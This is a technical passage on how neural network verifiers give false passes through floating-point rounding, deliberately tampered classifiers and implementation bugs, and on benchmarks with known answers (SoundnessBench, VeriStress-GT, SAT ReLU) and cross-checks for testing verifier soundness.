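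They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST, they found a counterexample, so MIPVerify's pass was false. Winograd convolution, which is faster but rounds more, had the most false passes, with 32 in 64 cases. In the printed examples, the margin at the counterexample is up to 0.0007 below zero with Winograd and at most a few millionths below zero with the other four methods.

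Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the limit, so this 26% isn't an error rate for ordinary images. False passes were harder to produce with CROWN, an incomplete forerunner of α,β-CROWN with looser bounds. It passed 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the adjusted ones, so they had to construct a special network to get a false pass from it.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding inside the verifier. They built a small network whose answer depends on whether rounding removes a 1 when it is added to two huge numbers that cancel. The network added the numbers in an order that kept the 1. MIPVerify left the order to its solver, which lost the 1. As a result, MIPVerify gave a false pass on all 8,500 variants with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK.

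They then hid this mechanism in an ordinary MNIST classifier, where a small change to the image could shift the predicted digit by one. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause an error on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the unmodified classifier. The correct figure was 100%, so all of its passes were false.

Their preliminary tests of other verifiers gave mixed results. Neurify passed all 1,000 images, but its bounds contained infinities and invalid numbers. A separate bug may therefore have been responsible. nnenum gave false passes on 180 of 980 images and "unknown" on the rest. RefinePoly, which combines bound propagation with mixed-integer programming, gave false passes on 33 of 980. ReluVal answered correctly on the small network but couldn't process the larger one.

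Two standard attacks ran the network on many inputs. One found the hidden behaviour for more than 30% of the images, and the other for more than 90%. Both failed against a more elaborate version, so running the network is a useful but unreliable check here.

### A defence by small weight changes

Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before running the verifier, a defence that takes little compute. This barely affects ordinary networks, and the MNIST classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%. But the huge numbers no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is far larger than 1, so it no longer matters whether rounding loses the 1.

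About half the time, the remainder's sign permanently disables the hidden behaviour. Otherwise, the behaviour remains and the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images.

A clean result after one random change is therefore weak evidence about the original network. The user can repeat the test with new random changes (after ten, the chance that all of them disabled the behaviour is about one in a thousand) or deploy the changed network that the verifier approved. The defence also works only against this kind of exact cancellation. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and random changes don't help with Jia and Rinard's borderline images, which involve no hidden mechanism to disturb.

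### One network file, several behaviours

Szász and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier attack, targeted the deployed network instead of the verifier. They modified the same MNIST classifier to make its behaviour depend on how the computer carried out a sum. It kept its accuracy of 98.11% in most settings, but in the triggering settings it shifted its predictions and accuracy fell to 0.11%.

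Of Szász and colleagues' five networks, one misbehaved in single precision and another in double precision. The other three, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, responded to the order of addition. The researchers ran these three in eight settings, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor (CPU and GPU), and batches of one or ten images. Order1 misbehaved in five settings. In PyTorch on the GPU, for example, its accuracy was 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten. Order2 misbehaved only in Flux on the GPU with single images, and Order3 did not misbehave in any setting.

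They then ran ten verifier configurations on the networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images. In the table, "caught" means that the tool correctly passed no image, and "missed" means that it gave false passes. The last column is for the network from the earlier attack.

| Verifier | Runs in | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 | Earlier network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
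| MN-BaB | 64-bit, GPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | 32-bit, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | not available |
| β-CROWN | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| β-CROWN | 64-bit, GPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| GCP-CROWN | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
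| RefinePoly | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefineZono | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed | solver error |

β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are part of α,β-CROWN. The last four verifiers belong to a collection called ERAN, and the DeepPoly and DeepZ methods in it include allowances for rounding. Every configuration missed the precision network and Order3. When a tool missed a network, it usually reported that 97% of the images were robust, just as for the unmodified classifier.

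In single precision, the precision network got almost every test image wrong, yet most of the verifiers passed 97% of the images. A user could catch this by comparing verified accuracy with ordinary accuracy, but only if they measured ordinary accuracy in the setting where the network will run. In double precision, ordinary accuracy would be 98.11%, so the comparison would look normal.

Some of the correct results are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. MIPVerify and MN-BaB detected Order1 because their calculations happened to trigger its bad behaviour. Szász and colleagues also call the successes on Order2 lucky accidents, since nothing in those methods guarantees them.

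The evidence is weaker for Order3, because none of the eight settings triggered it. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover every possible order, since nobody can list the orders a complex system might use. Without Order3, the case against the four ERAN tools depends on the precision network, where ERAN calculated in 64 bits and the deployed network in 32. The other six configurations also missed Order2, which misbehaved in a setting the researchers ran.

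A verifier that uses outward rounding rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the deployed network's result if both add in the same order, but not necessarily otherwise. In double precision, adding $1 + 1 + 2^{53}$ from left to right involves no rounding, so the interval contains only $2^{53} + 2$. A program that starts with $2^{53}$ and adds the 1s one at a time rounds each sum back to $2^{53}$, which is outside the interval.

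### Verifying the program instead

One way to close the gap is to verify the code that runs. Software verifiers do this for C programs and can model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program contains one property to check, which holds in 450 programs and fails in 462.

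The bit-level view matters because rounding can make a property that holds mathematically fail in the program. The function $x / (1 + |x|)$, which some networks use instead of ReLU, never decreases in exact arithmetic as $x$ grows. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.000003.

Manino and colleagues established most of the correct answers without relying on a verifier. For functions of one number, they could try every possible 32-bit input. Other programs have known answers by construction. Two groups of networks came from VNN-COMP, and for these they reran the known counterexamples in C. For the 125 properties in these groups that are supposed to hold, they had to trust verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

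Each tool had 15 minutes per program. Of the 7,296 runs, 11% ended in a correct verdict, 3% in a wrong one and the rest in no verdict. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong. Only ten of these were false passes, all from a tool called PeSCo on networks that encode logic puzzles. The other 215 were false alarms, from CBMC (121), Pinaka (82) and UAutomizer (12).

The false alarms came mainly from missing function definitions, not rounding. Many of the programs call functions from C's math library, such as the exponential, that some verifiers have no definition for. CBMC mostly lets such a function return any value, or any value in a plausible range, which produces counterexamples that no real run would reproduce. Supplying the code of one such library reduced CBMC's false alarms from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, but PeSCo's false passes rose from 10 to 27 with the same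 code.

The benchmark also exposed an ordinary bug in ESBMC, a software verifier that Manino and colleagues help develop. They ran old versions of ESBMC on the same programs. The 2022 version passed 584 of them, and 234 of those passes were false. They traced the surge in false passes to a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. Nobody had noticed the bug until the first version of NeuroCodeBench came out. The 2024 version gave no false passes, but only 76 correct ones. So bit-level modelling removes one source of false passes but leaves the tool as exposed to bugs as any other.

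### What the remedies cost

Outward rounding mainly protects the verifier's own calculation. Murray calls it an established remedy and names PyRAT as a tool that uses it. To cover the deployed network as well, the verifier has to know that network's precision and order of operations. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip could invalidate the guarantee. The intervals can also become too wide to prove anything. On a CIFAR-10 network, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs verified 41.26% of the test images in real arithmetic, but only 0.02% when it ran in single precision and accounted for rounding.

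Bit-exact models avoid guesswork about the arithmetic, but they don't yet scale. In NeuroCodeBench 2.0, CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement-learning problems, whose networks have only a few hundred neurons, and the other seven tools solved none. A proof about a bit-exact model also holds only for the code that was verified, compiled so that it performs the same operations. Results from exact solvers, which work with fractions, apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard know of no deep-learning library that offers this.

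Another option is to restrict the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the numerical error completely. The user then has to train and deploy this kind of network, which researchers have studied much less than ordinary networks.

A safety margin is the simplest remedy to apply. One might verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, or require the margin to stay above a small positive number. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin chosen by feel guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify its rounding errors. The required margin has to come from a bound on those errors. For a sum of $n$ numbers, such a bound holds in every order of addition:

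$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \;\lesssim\; (n-1)\,u \sum_i |x_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, or $2^{-24}$ in single precision. On the three-digit machine, $u$ is 0.005, and the bound for the sum above is about 40. The actual errors were 8 and 2. A verifier that used this bound would refuse to certify the margin of 3, which is the right decision but would also rule out many harmless sums.

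Murray applies error bounds of this kind to whole networks. The certifier passes an input $x$ only if

$$m(x) - L\varepsilon - E > 0,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the margin can change with distance, and $E$ limits the rounding error at $x$ and at every other input within the radius. In double precision the extra term cost nothing on the networks tested. In single precision, the share of certified test images fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a double-precision run of itself tightened the bound and brought CIFAR-10 back to 32.95%. In half precision (16 bits), the method certified nothing.

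### Networks that nobody has tampered with

Whether a proof in real arithmetic is still useful depends partly on who supplied the network. At the usual radii, Murray's search found no counterexample for any certified test image on three naturally trained networks, which offers some reassurance about networks supplied in good faith. Murray then altered each network's weights so that large numbers cancelled inside it, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The exact-arithmetic certifier still passed thousands of images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The certifier can't distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it doesn't account for rounding error.

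When Manino and colleagues translated VNN-COMP networks into C for NeuroCodeBench, 206 of the 208 properties with known counterexamples still had one that worked. Rounding and other implementation details therefore changed few of these verdicts. But this evidence covers only failures that verifiers had found, so it is not direct evidence about passes.

Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier that ignores floating-point error gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs, and their 82 false passes came from normally trained networks. Murray's reassuring result doesn't contradict this, because it concerns ordinary test images and a conservative certifier, which usually passes only properties that hold with some margin. A complete verifier also passes properties that hold by a tiny margin, and an attacker who can choose the input can search for those cases.

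A real-arithmetic proof with a comfortable margin is still strong evidence if the user trained the network and nobody chose the inputs with the verifier in mind. Jia and Rinard usually saw errors of a few millionths, which are far too small to overturn a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin but can overturn one of $10^{-7}$. An "unsat" result doesn't include this bound, so a user who wants to rely on the proof needs the verifier to report it.

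## Test instances whose answers are known in advance

Showing that a pass is false requires a counterexample, and for most benchmark queries nobody has one. VNN-COMP lets a pass stand unless an entrant produces a valid counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

This rule works for easy queries, where at least one entrant is likely to find any counterexample that exists, but it fails for hard ones. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed 60 robustness queries to the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues report that 18 of them come from a pool that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 1,000 seconds. If a new verifier returns unsat on one of these 18, α,β-CROWN has no answer to compare with it, and its attack has presumably already failed to find a counterexample. The results table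 would look the same whether the new verifier had made real progress or had a bug.

Testers can avoid this problem by building queries whose answers they know. Misclassified inputs are the simplest known-false instances, but they test only part of a verifier. In case C, for instance, the quick attack at the start of the run succeeds, and the verifier never starts its proof engine. A tool whose proof engine returned "verified" for every query would still get C and D right, and almost certainly B, where one point in eight is a counterexample. The tester can reach the proof engine only by switching off the attack, if the tool allows that, or by using a query whose counterexample the attack misses.

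### SoundnessBench: planting a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues take the second approach, training networks to give wrong outputs at chosen points and correct outputs wherever an attack is likely to search.

For each network, Zhou and colleagues draw 20 random centres with random labels, keeping the boxes around them apart. They plant a counterexample for ten of the centres by moving every coordinate of the centre up or down by between 0.98ε and ε, which puts the planted point close to a corner of the box. The other ten are "regular" instances with nothing planted, so that developers can't assume that every answer is sat.

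Training then minimises the sum of two losses. The first makes the network wrong at the planted points. If $x'_i$ is a planted point, $y_i$ the label of its centre and $y'_i$ the wrong class, the loss over the $n = 10$ planted points is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CEX}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\; f_{y_i}(x'_i) - f_{y'_i}(x'_i) + \lambda\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

The published formula seems to evaluate the first logit at the centre, but the condition it is meant to enforce compares both logits at the planted point. The loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A standard training loss would keep widening the lead, making the point easier for an attack to find. A lead of 0.01 is still thousands of times larger than the rounding errors of a few millionths that Jia and Rinard usually saw.

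The second loss is adversarial training. In each epoch, or pass through the data, an attack searches all 20 boxes for inputs that the network gets wrong, and training corrects the network there. Using only the newest attack result for each box did not work, because correcting one point often broke the network at points it had handled correctly before. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a sliding window $W_i$ of the perturbations from the last 300 epochs and train on all of them:

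$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n} \frac{1}{|W_i|} \sum_{\delta \in W_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a centre, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the label a low probability.

The margin loss and the long window were both necessary. In a test on four small convolutional set-ups, a window of one or ten epochs left no counterexamples hidden. With a window of 300 epochs, between 5.8 and 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden on average. Without the margin loss, the average was at most 1.2.

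After training, the instances are filtered with a stronger attack. The training attack makes up to 150 attempts of 150 steps each, while the filter makes 1,000 attempts of 5,000 steps and adds AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. Of the 260 planted points, 206 survived, and the filter removed all ten from one network with average pooling. The surviving points lie in very small misclassified regions. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 in a box of radius 0.5 and 0.00073 in a box of radius 0.2.

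The benchmark has 26 networks of nine designs, with inputs of only 10, 25 or 75 numbers. Larger networks would mostly produce timeouts, and a verifier that times out can't return a false pass. The table gives each verifier's results as counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | Planted instances it could process | False passes | Regular instances passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | 90 of 260 |
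| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | 91 of 260 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | 93 of 260 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 | 95 of 260 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 34 of 240 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | 41 of 260 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | 48 of 240 |

The average-pooling bug caused the false passes by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The cause of Marabou's false passes is unknown, though its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi. All 29 of them are on three networks, where Marabou passed 29 of the 30 planted instances and all 30 regular ones. If a verifier passes both groups at nearly the same rate, its results probably don't depend on the network.

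The verifiers also missed most of the planted counterexamples. PyRAT found none. α,β-CROWN had the highest rate, 65% on the sigmoid networks, but that figure averages the rates for two networks, one of which has only one planted counterexample, and finding that one accounts for 50 of the 65 percentage points.

SoundnessBench can miss sizeable bugs. In the trials with artificially shrunken bounds, the first false pass appeared when the bounds were shrunk by 26%, so a bug that made all bounds 20% too narrow would have gone unnoticed on those four networks. The number of false passes is also a poor guide to the size of the bug. On one network, NeuralSAT gave its first false pass at 27% and passed all nine planted instances at 33%, while α,β-CROWN gave its first at 28% but didn't pass all nine until 62%.

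### VeriStress-GT: labels proved by construction

Nobody knows the true answers to SoundnessBench's regular instances, because attacks found no counterexamples but could have missed some. In VeriStress-GT, Troxell and colleagues instead build networks around a mathematical fact that guarantees that the property being verified holds.

One of their constructions adds a layer that maps the whole box to a single point. For the example network and the box of case A, the layer could be

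$$u_1 = 0.7 + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.8),$$
$$u_2 = 0.3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.2 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.4).$$

Inside the box, $x_1$ is between 0.6 and 0.8 and $x_2$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, so all four ReLUs are zero and the layer always returns (0.7, 0.3). If the example network takes $u_1$ and $u_2$ as its inputs, its logits are (0.4, 0, 0.1) everywhere in the box, so class 0 has the highest logit by a margin of 0.3. Troxell and colleagues put networks of up to 50 layers after the added layer.

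These instances were still easy. Four of the five verifiers passed all five instances, in less than six seconds on average, and the fifth, nnenum, couldn't process them. Even crude bounds show that the ReLUs in the added layer output zero, which leaves a single point to evaluate.

Networks with paired biases are harder. Two neurons receive the same number $s$ but add different constants to it, and the logit of the required class is a small positive constant plus the difference between the neurons, for example

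$$0.05 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s + 0.1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.1).$$

The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the logit is at least 0.05. All the other logits are zero, so the property holds. But if $s$ ranges from −1 to 1 and a verifier bounds the two ReLUs separately, the first can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 0.9, which gives a lower bound of −0.85 on the logit. To prove the property, the verifier has to take into account that both neurons depend on the same $s$, or split the range of $s$. The five verifiers proved between 31 and 36 of the 46 instances of this kind.

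In another family of instances, each convolutional layer shrinks any change to the input by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.7 and ten layers, only about 3% of the change is left at the end, too little to overcome the margin. All five verifiers proved all 50 of these instances.

Some of the 225 labels are less secure than Troxell and colleagues suggest when they describe them all as analytically proved. For the 22 polynomial networks, they search the box from 50 random starting points for a point where the two logits are equal. They keep the instance if they find none, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such point exists. Another 31 labels depend on the accuracy of an optimisation solver.

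| Verifier | unsat (correct) | sat (false alarm) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight false alarms are about 1% of the 773 definite answers.

### A radius just above the exact one

The 31 instances whose labels depend on a solver can be turned into known-false ones. For these, Troxell and colleagues compute the network's exact robustness radius. For each class $k$ other than the required class $c$, the solver finds the smallest change to the input that lets $k$ draw level:

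$$t_k = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty : f_k(x_0+\delta) \ge f_c(x_0+\delta)\}, \qquad r^* = \min_{k \ne c} t_k.$$

On the example network, with centre (0.7, 0.3) and class 0 required, it takes a change of 0.2 to reach class 1 and 0.15 to reach class 2, so $r^* = 0.15$. For any smaller ε the property is true, and the only error a verifier can make is a false alarm. A test can expose a false pass only if ε is at least $r^*$.

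ε should also be close to $r^*$, so that counterexamples are rare. At ε = 0.3 (case B), they fill an eighth of the box, and a quick attack can easily find one. At ε = 0.15015, they fill only one corner, about one two-millionth of the box. An attack that follows the gradient would still go straight to that corner because this network is so simple, but it might not in a larger network. If ε is too close to $r^*$, though, rounding and the solver's tolerance make the label doubtful.

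Known-false labels of this kind are easier to trust than known-true ones. The solver returns the input at which the other class's score equals the original class's, and running the network slightly beyond that point confirms the counterexample. A known-true label depends on the solver not having missed a smaller change to the input that also makes the scores equal. These instances exposed the presolve bug in which only the last alternative counted.

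### SAT ReLU: logic formulas as networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester based the known answers in the SAT ReLU benchmark on whether logical formulas are satisfiable. Each formula is a list of clauses, and a clause is true if at least one of its statements is true. The formula is satisfiable if its variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. SAT ReLU has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each formula is converted into a network with one hidden layer.

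Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", which is satisfiable because exactly one of a and b can be true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a ReLU expression for a clause, which for "a or b" becomes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. It is 0 when both are false and 1 otherwise. In the second clause, $1-a$ and $1-b$ take the place of $a$ and $b$. Subtracting the ReLUs for both clauses from 1 gives the first output:

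$$y_1 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

It reaches 1 only if no clause fails. But a verifier works with whole ranges, and $a = b = 0.5$ also gives $y_1 = 1$. A second output excludes such values:

$$y_2 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - b).$$

On the square from 0 to 1, $y_2$ is zero at the four corners and positive everywhere else. The query, with $y_1$ as `Y_0` and $y_2$ as `Y_1`, is then:

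```
(assert (>= X_0 0))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (>= X_1 0))
(assert (<= X_1 1))
(assert (>= Y_0 1))
(assert (<= Y_1 0))
```

The only counterexamples are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b" makes the formula unsatisfiable, so the correct answer changes to unsat.

Random sampling would almost never hit two isolated points. An attack that pushes inputs to the edge of the box reaches corners easily, but with 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ corners, and it must find one that satisfies every clause. The satisfiable instances also leave no slack, since $y_1$ never exceeds 1. A verifier that rounds its upper bound for $y_1$ down by even a tiny amount can lose the counterexample and give a false pass. Rounding does not affect the counterexamples themselves, because a computer handles zeros, ones and halves exactly.

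Manino and colleagues include 96 programs of this type in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, and 48 of them have counterexamples. PeSCo gave false passes to 10 of those 48.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a verifier gives no false pass on $n$ known-false instances. If its true false-pass rate on such instances is $p$, and the instances are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

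$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a verifier gives no false passes on SAT ReLU's 50 satisfiable formulas, the upper bound on its false-pass rate is about 6%. A tester would need 3,000 such instances to bring that bound below 0.1%.

The bound applies only to instances of the same kind as those tested. α,β-CROWN gave no false pass on 186 planted instances from the SoundnessBench networks without average pooling, which puts the bound at 1.6%. But on the networks with average pooling, it falsely passed 10 of 20 instances when splitting on neurons.

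The 186 instances are also probably not independent. They come from only 22 networks, and the false passes that Zhou and colleagues found tend to affect either nearly all of a network's instances or none of them. If each network counts once, the bound rises to about 13%.

Timeouts can also make a verifier look more reliable than it is. PyRAT had no false passes on SoundnessBench, but it failed to prove any regular instance with average pooling or tanh, so its results on those networks are weak evidence of soundness. Excluding those networks reduces its planted instances from 186 to 148 and raises the bound from 1.6% to 2%. This is a good reason to mix known-false instances with similar ones that the tool can prove.

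### When developers know the test set

A developer who can recognise a test instance can treat it differently. Kaulen and colleagues made this easy for SoundnessBench by stating in bold in their 2025 report that "All instances are SAT". The competition version therefore lacked the protection that the regular instances gave the original. A team could have switched off its proof engine for this one benchmark to avoid any risk of a penalty, though there is no sign that anyone did. Guessing sat would not have earned points, because a sat answer needs a valid counterexample.

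The 2026 version has 60 instances and two networks, one of them with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back later. Its description no longer includes the sentence about sat, but Ladner and colleagues don't give the mix of answers, so the omission doesn't prove that some instances are now unsat. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark in both years and also competes, so at least one entrant may know the answers. But the original SoundnessBench paper, which members of that team co-wrote, reported false passes by α,β-CROWN itself.

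Developers can tune a verifier to a benchmark without being dishonest. SobolBox's developer presumably added the separate search mode for binary inputs and outputs with SAT ReLU in mind. That mode never returns unsat, so a clean record on SAT ReLU provides no evidence about the sampling method that SobolBox uses elsewhere.

Fresh instances are the best defence, and all three methods can produce them. Zhou and colleagues retrained two of their networks from four new random seeds each, and between 4 and 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden in each retrained network. New formulas and new VeriStress-GT networks are even easier to produce because they need little or no training. With fresh instances, the tester can keep the answers private and mix true properties with false ones. A published set remains useful for checking that an old bug hasn't returned, but new attacks can find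 its planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planted points against every new attack and retraining the networks when one succeeds.

The 2026 competition scoring rules printed by Ladner and colleagues make no exception for instances with known answers, so a false pass still earns points if no entrant finds the planted counterexample. The organisers say they will explore using the known answers in future competitions.

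## Checking verdicts against concrete runs, altered queries and other verifiers

Instances with known answers test a verifier on networks built for testing. A user usually has a pass on some other network, where the right answer is unknown. The user can run the network on chosen inputs, rerun the verifier with the query in a different form, or run another verifier. Any of these checks can prove that a pass is false, but none can prove that it is true.

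### Attacking the property after it passes

Most verifiers search for a counterexample before they report a pass. But that search usually reads the network and the query with the same code as the proof, so a misread file can make both wrong. A second search should share as little as possible with the verifier. It should run the original ONNX file in ordinary inference software and take the input box and required class from the dataset instead of the query file, so that it can also catch mistakes in the query.

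The standard method is projected gradient descent. It starts at a point in the box, computes how each coordinate affects the margin, takes a small step that lowers the margin, and moves any coordinate outside the box back to the edge. In case B, the margin at the centre is 0.3, and it falls when $x_1$ decreases or $x_2$ increases. With steps of 0.1, the attack moves to (0.6, 0.4), where the margin is 0.1, and then to (0.5, 0.5), where it is −0.1, so a pass on case B is false.

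An attack that finds no counterexample is much weaker evidence. In case B, where one point in eight is a counterexample, the chance that 100 random points all miss is about two in a million. With ε = 0.15015, where counterexamples fill about one two-millionth of the box, a million random points have only a 39% chance of hitting one. Gradients help, but even a strong gradient attack missed the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

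### Checking the verifier's bounds

If a verifier's bounds are sound, each neuron's value stays within its bounds for every input in the box. A tester can sample inputs from the box, record each neuron's value and look for one outside its bounds. Such a value shows that a bound is wrong, even if the verdict is correct. The first layer where this happens is the place to start looking for the bug.

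Suppose a bug makes a verifier shrink every radius by 60%. In case A it uses a radius of 0.04 and computes that $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.32 and 0.48. The verdict, unsat, is correct, so it doesn't reveal the bug. But the true range is 0.2 to 0.6, and about 36% of random points in the box give values outside the computed range.

Random points are less useful in larger networks. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each of which can change by 0.1 in either direction. The sum can change by 10, but random changes mostly cancel and typically move it by only about 0.6. If the verifier's bounds wrongly limit the change to 5, random samples will practically never expose the error, but a tester who raises every input by 0.1 will see it on the first run. In deeper layers, a gradient attack on a single neuron can find inputs that push it outside its bounds.

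ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, has a built-in check of this kind. According to Ladner and colleagues, it compares sampled runs with the bounds from its own analysis to detect unsound code. They cite a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui, whose title uses the term "concrete-abstract consistency" for this idea.

Some verifiers deliberately compute bounds that correctly classified inputs may violate. CORA repeatedly shrinks the input region while keeping all the unsafe inputs inside it. Kaulen and colleagues describe a similar step in α,β-CROWN, which discards parts of the region that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the neurons' bounds for the rest. These tighter bounds only have to hold for possible counterexamples, so a correctly classified sample that violates them doesn't indicate a bug. The tester should check samples against the bounds computed before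 such a step. Similarly, once the verifier has split the input region, each set of bounds applies only to inputs in its own piece. If a sample from the region belongs to none of the pieces, the verifier has lost one.

Sampling finds errors only at the inputs somebody tries. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing the bounding rules so that a program can check them by symbolic reasoning. Its developers planted random bugs in the rules for every operation, such as changing a plus to a minus or a lower bound to an upper one. The checker caught all of them, usually in less than a second for simple operations. A verifier can still implement a correct rule incorrectly, and sampling can catch such errors because it tests the code that ran.

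### Queries whose answers must agree

Metamorphic testing, a software-testing technique, relies on known relations between the answers to different queries, so it can be used even when the answers themselves are unknown. For example, if a property holds on a box, it also holds on every box inside it.

A smaller box with a different centre is a better test than one with the same centre, which is easier to try but can miss a bug. For example, a verifier that shrinks every radius by 60% falsely passes case B and also passes the same property at every smaller radius around that centre, so its answers look consistent. The square from 0.4 to 0.6 in both coordinates lies inside the box of case B, and its centre (0.5, 0.5) is a counterexample. Shrinking this square doesn't remove its centre, so the verifier can still find the counterexample and return sat. That result contradicts its pass on the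 larger box, and running the network once at (0.5, 0.5) shows that the pass is wrong.

Reordering the alternatives in a query shouldn't change the answer either, but it does with the presolve bug that Troxell and colleagues found, in which only the last alternative counted. With ten classes, a tester can move each of the nine alternatives to the end in turn. If any of them is feasible, the faulty routine will return sat when that one is last.

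A program that always answers unsat would satisfy all of these relations. A tester can catch it by changing the required class and running the query again. Cases A, C and D use the same box and require classes 0, 1 and 2 respectively. No point can have two different predicted classes, so at most one of the three properties can hold, and a verifier that passes two of them is wrong whatever the network computes.

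An unknown or a timeout doesn't contradict any other verdict. A verifier may prove a property on a large box and run out of time on a smaller one because it split the problem differently.

### Rewriting the network

A check can also alter the network, as long as it still computes the same function. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network in this way to make the same property harder to verify.

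ReluSplitter mainly looks for ReLUs that are stable, meaning that their input never changes sign in the box. A stable ReLU is easy for a verifier because it needs no case split. In case A, $d = x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the neuron $y_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ is stable. ReluSplitter picks an offset inside this range, such as 0.4, and replaces the neuron with three:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - 0.4), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.4 - d), \qquad y_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + 0.4).$$

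If $d$ is 0.3, then $a$ is 0, $b$ is 0.1 and $y_0$ is 0.3, as before. The output is unchanged for every $d$ because $a - b$ always equals $d - 0.4$. But both $a$ and $b$ switch on or off in the middle of the box, so a verifier may have to split on them. ReluSplitter can also multiply the inputs of $a$ and $b$ by constants of opposite sign and undo the scaling afterwards. In convolutional layers it replaces a whole filter, with one offset for all positions, and picks the offset that makes the most outputs unstable.

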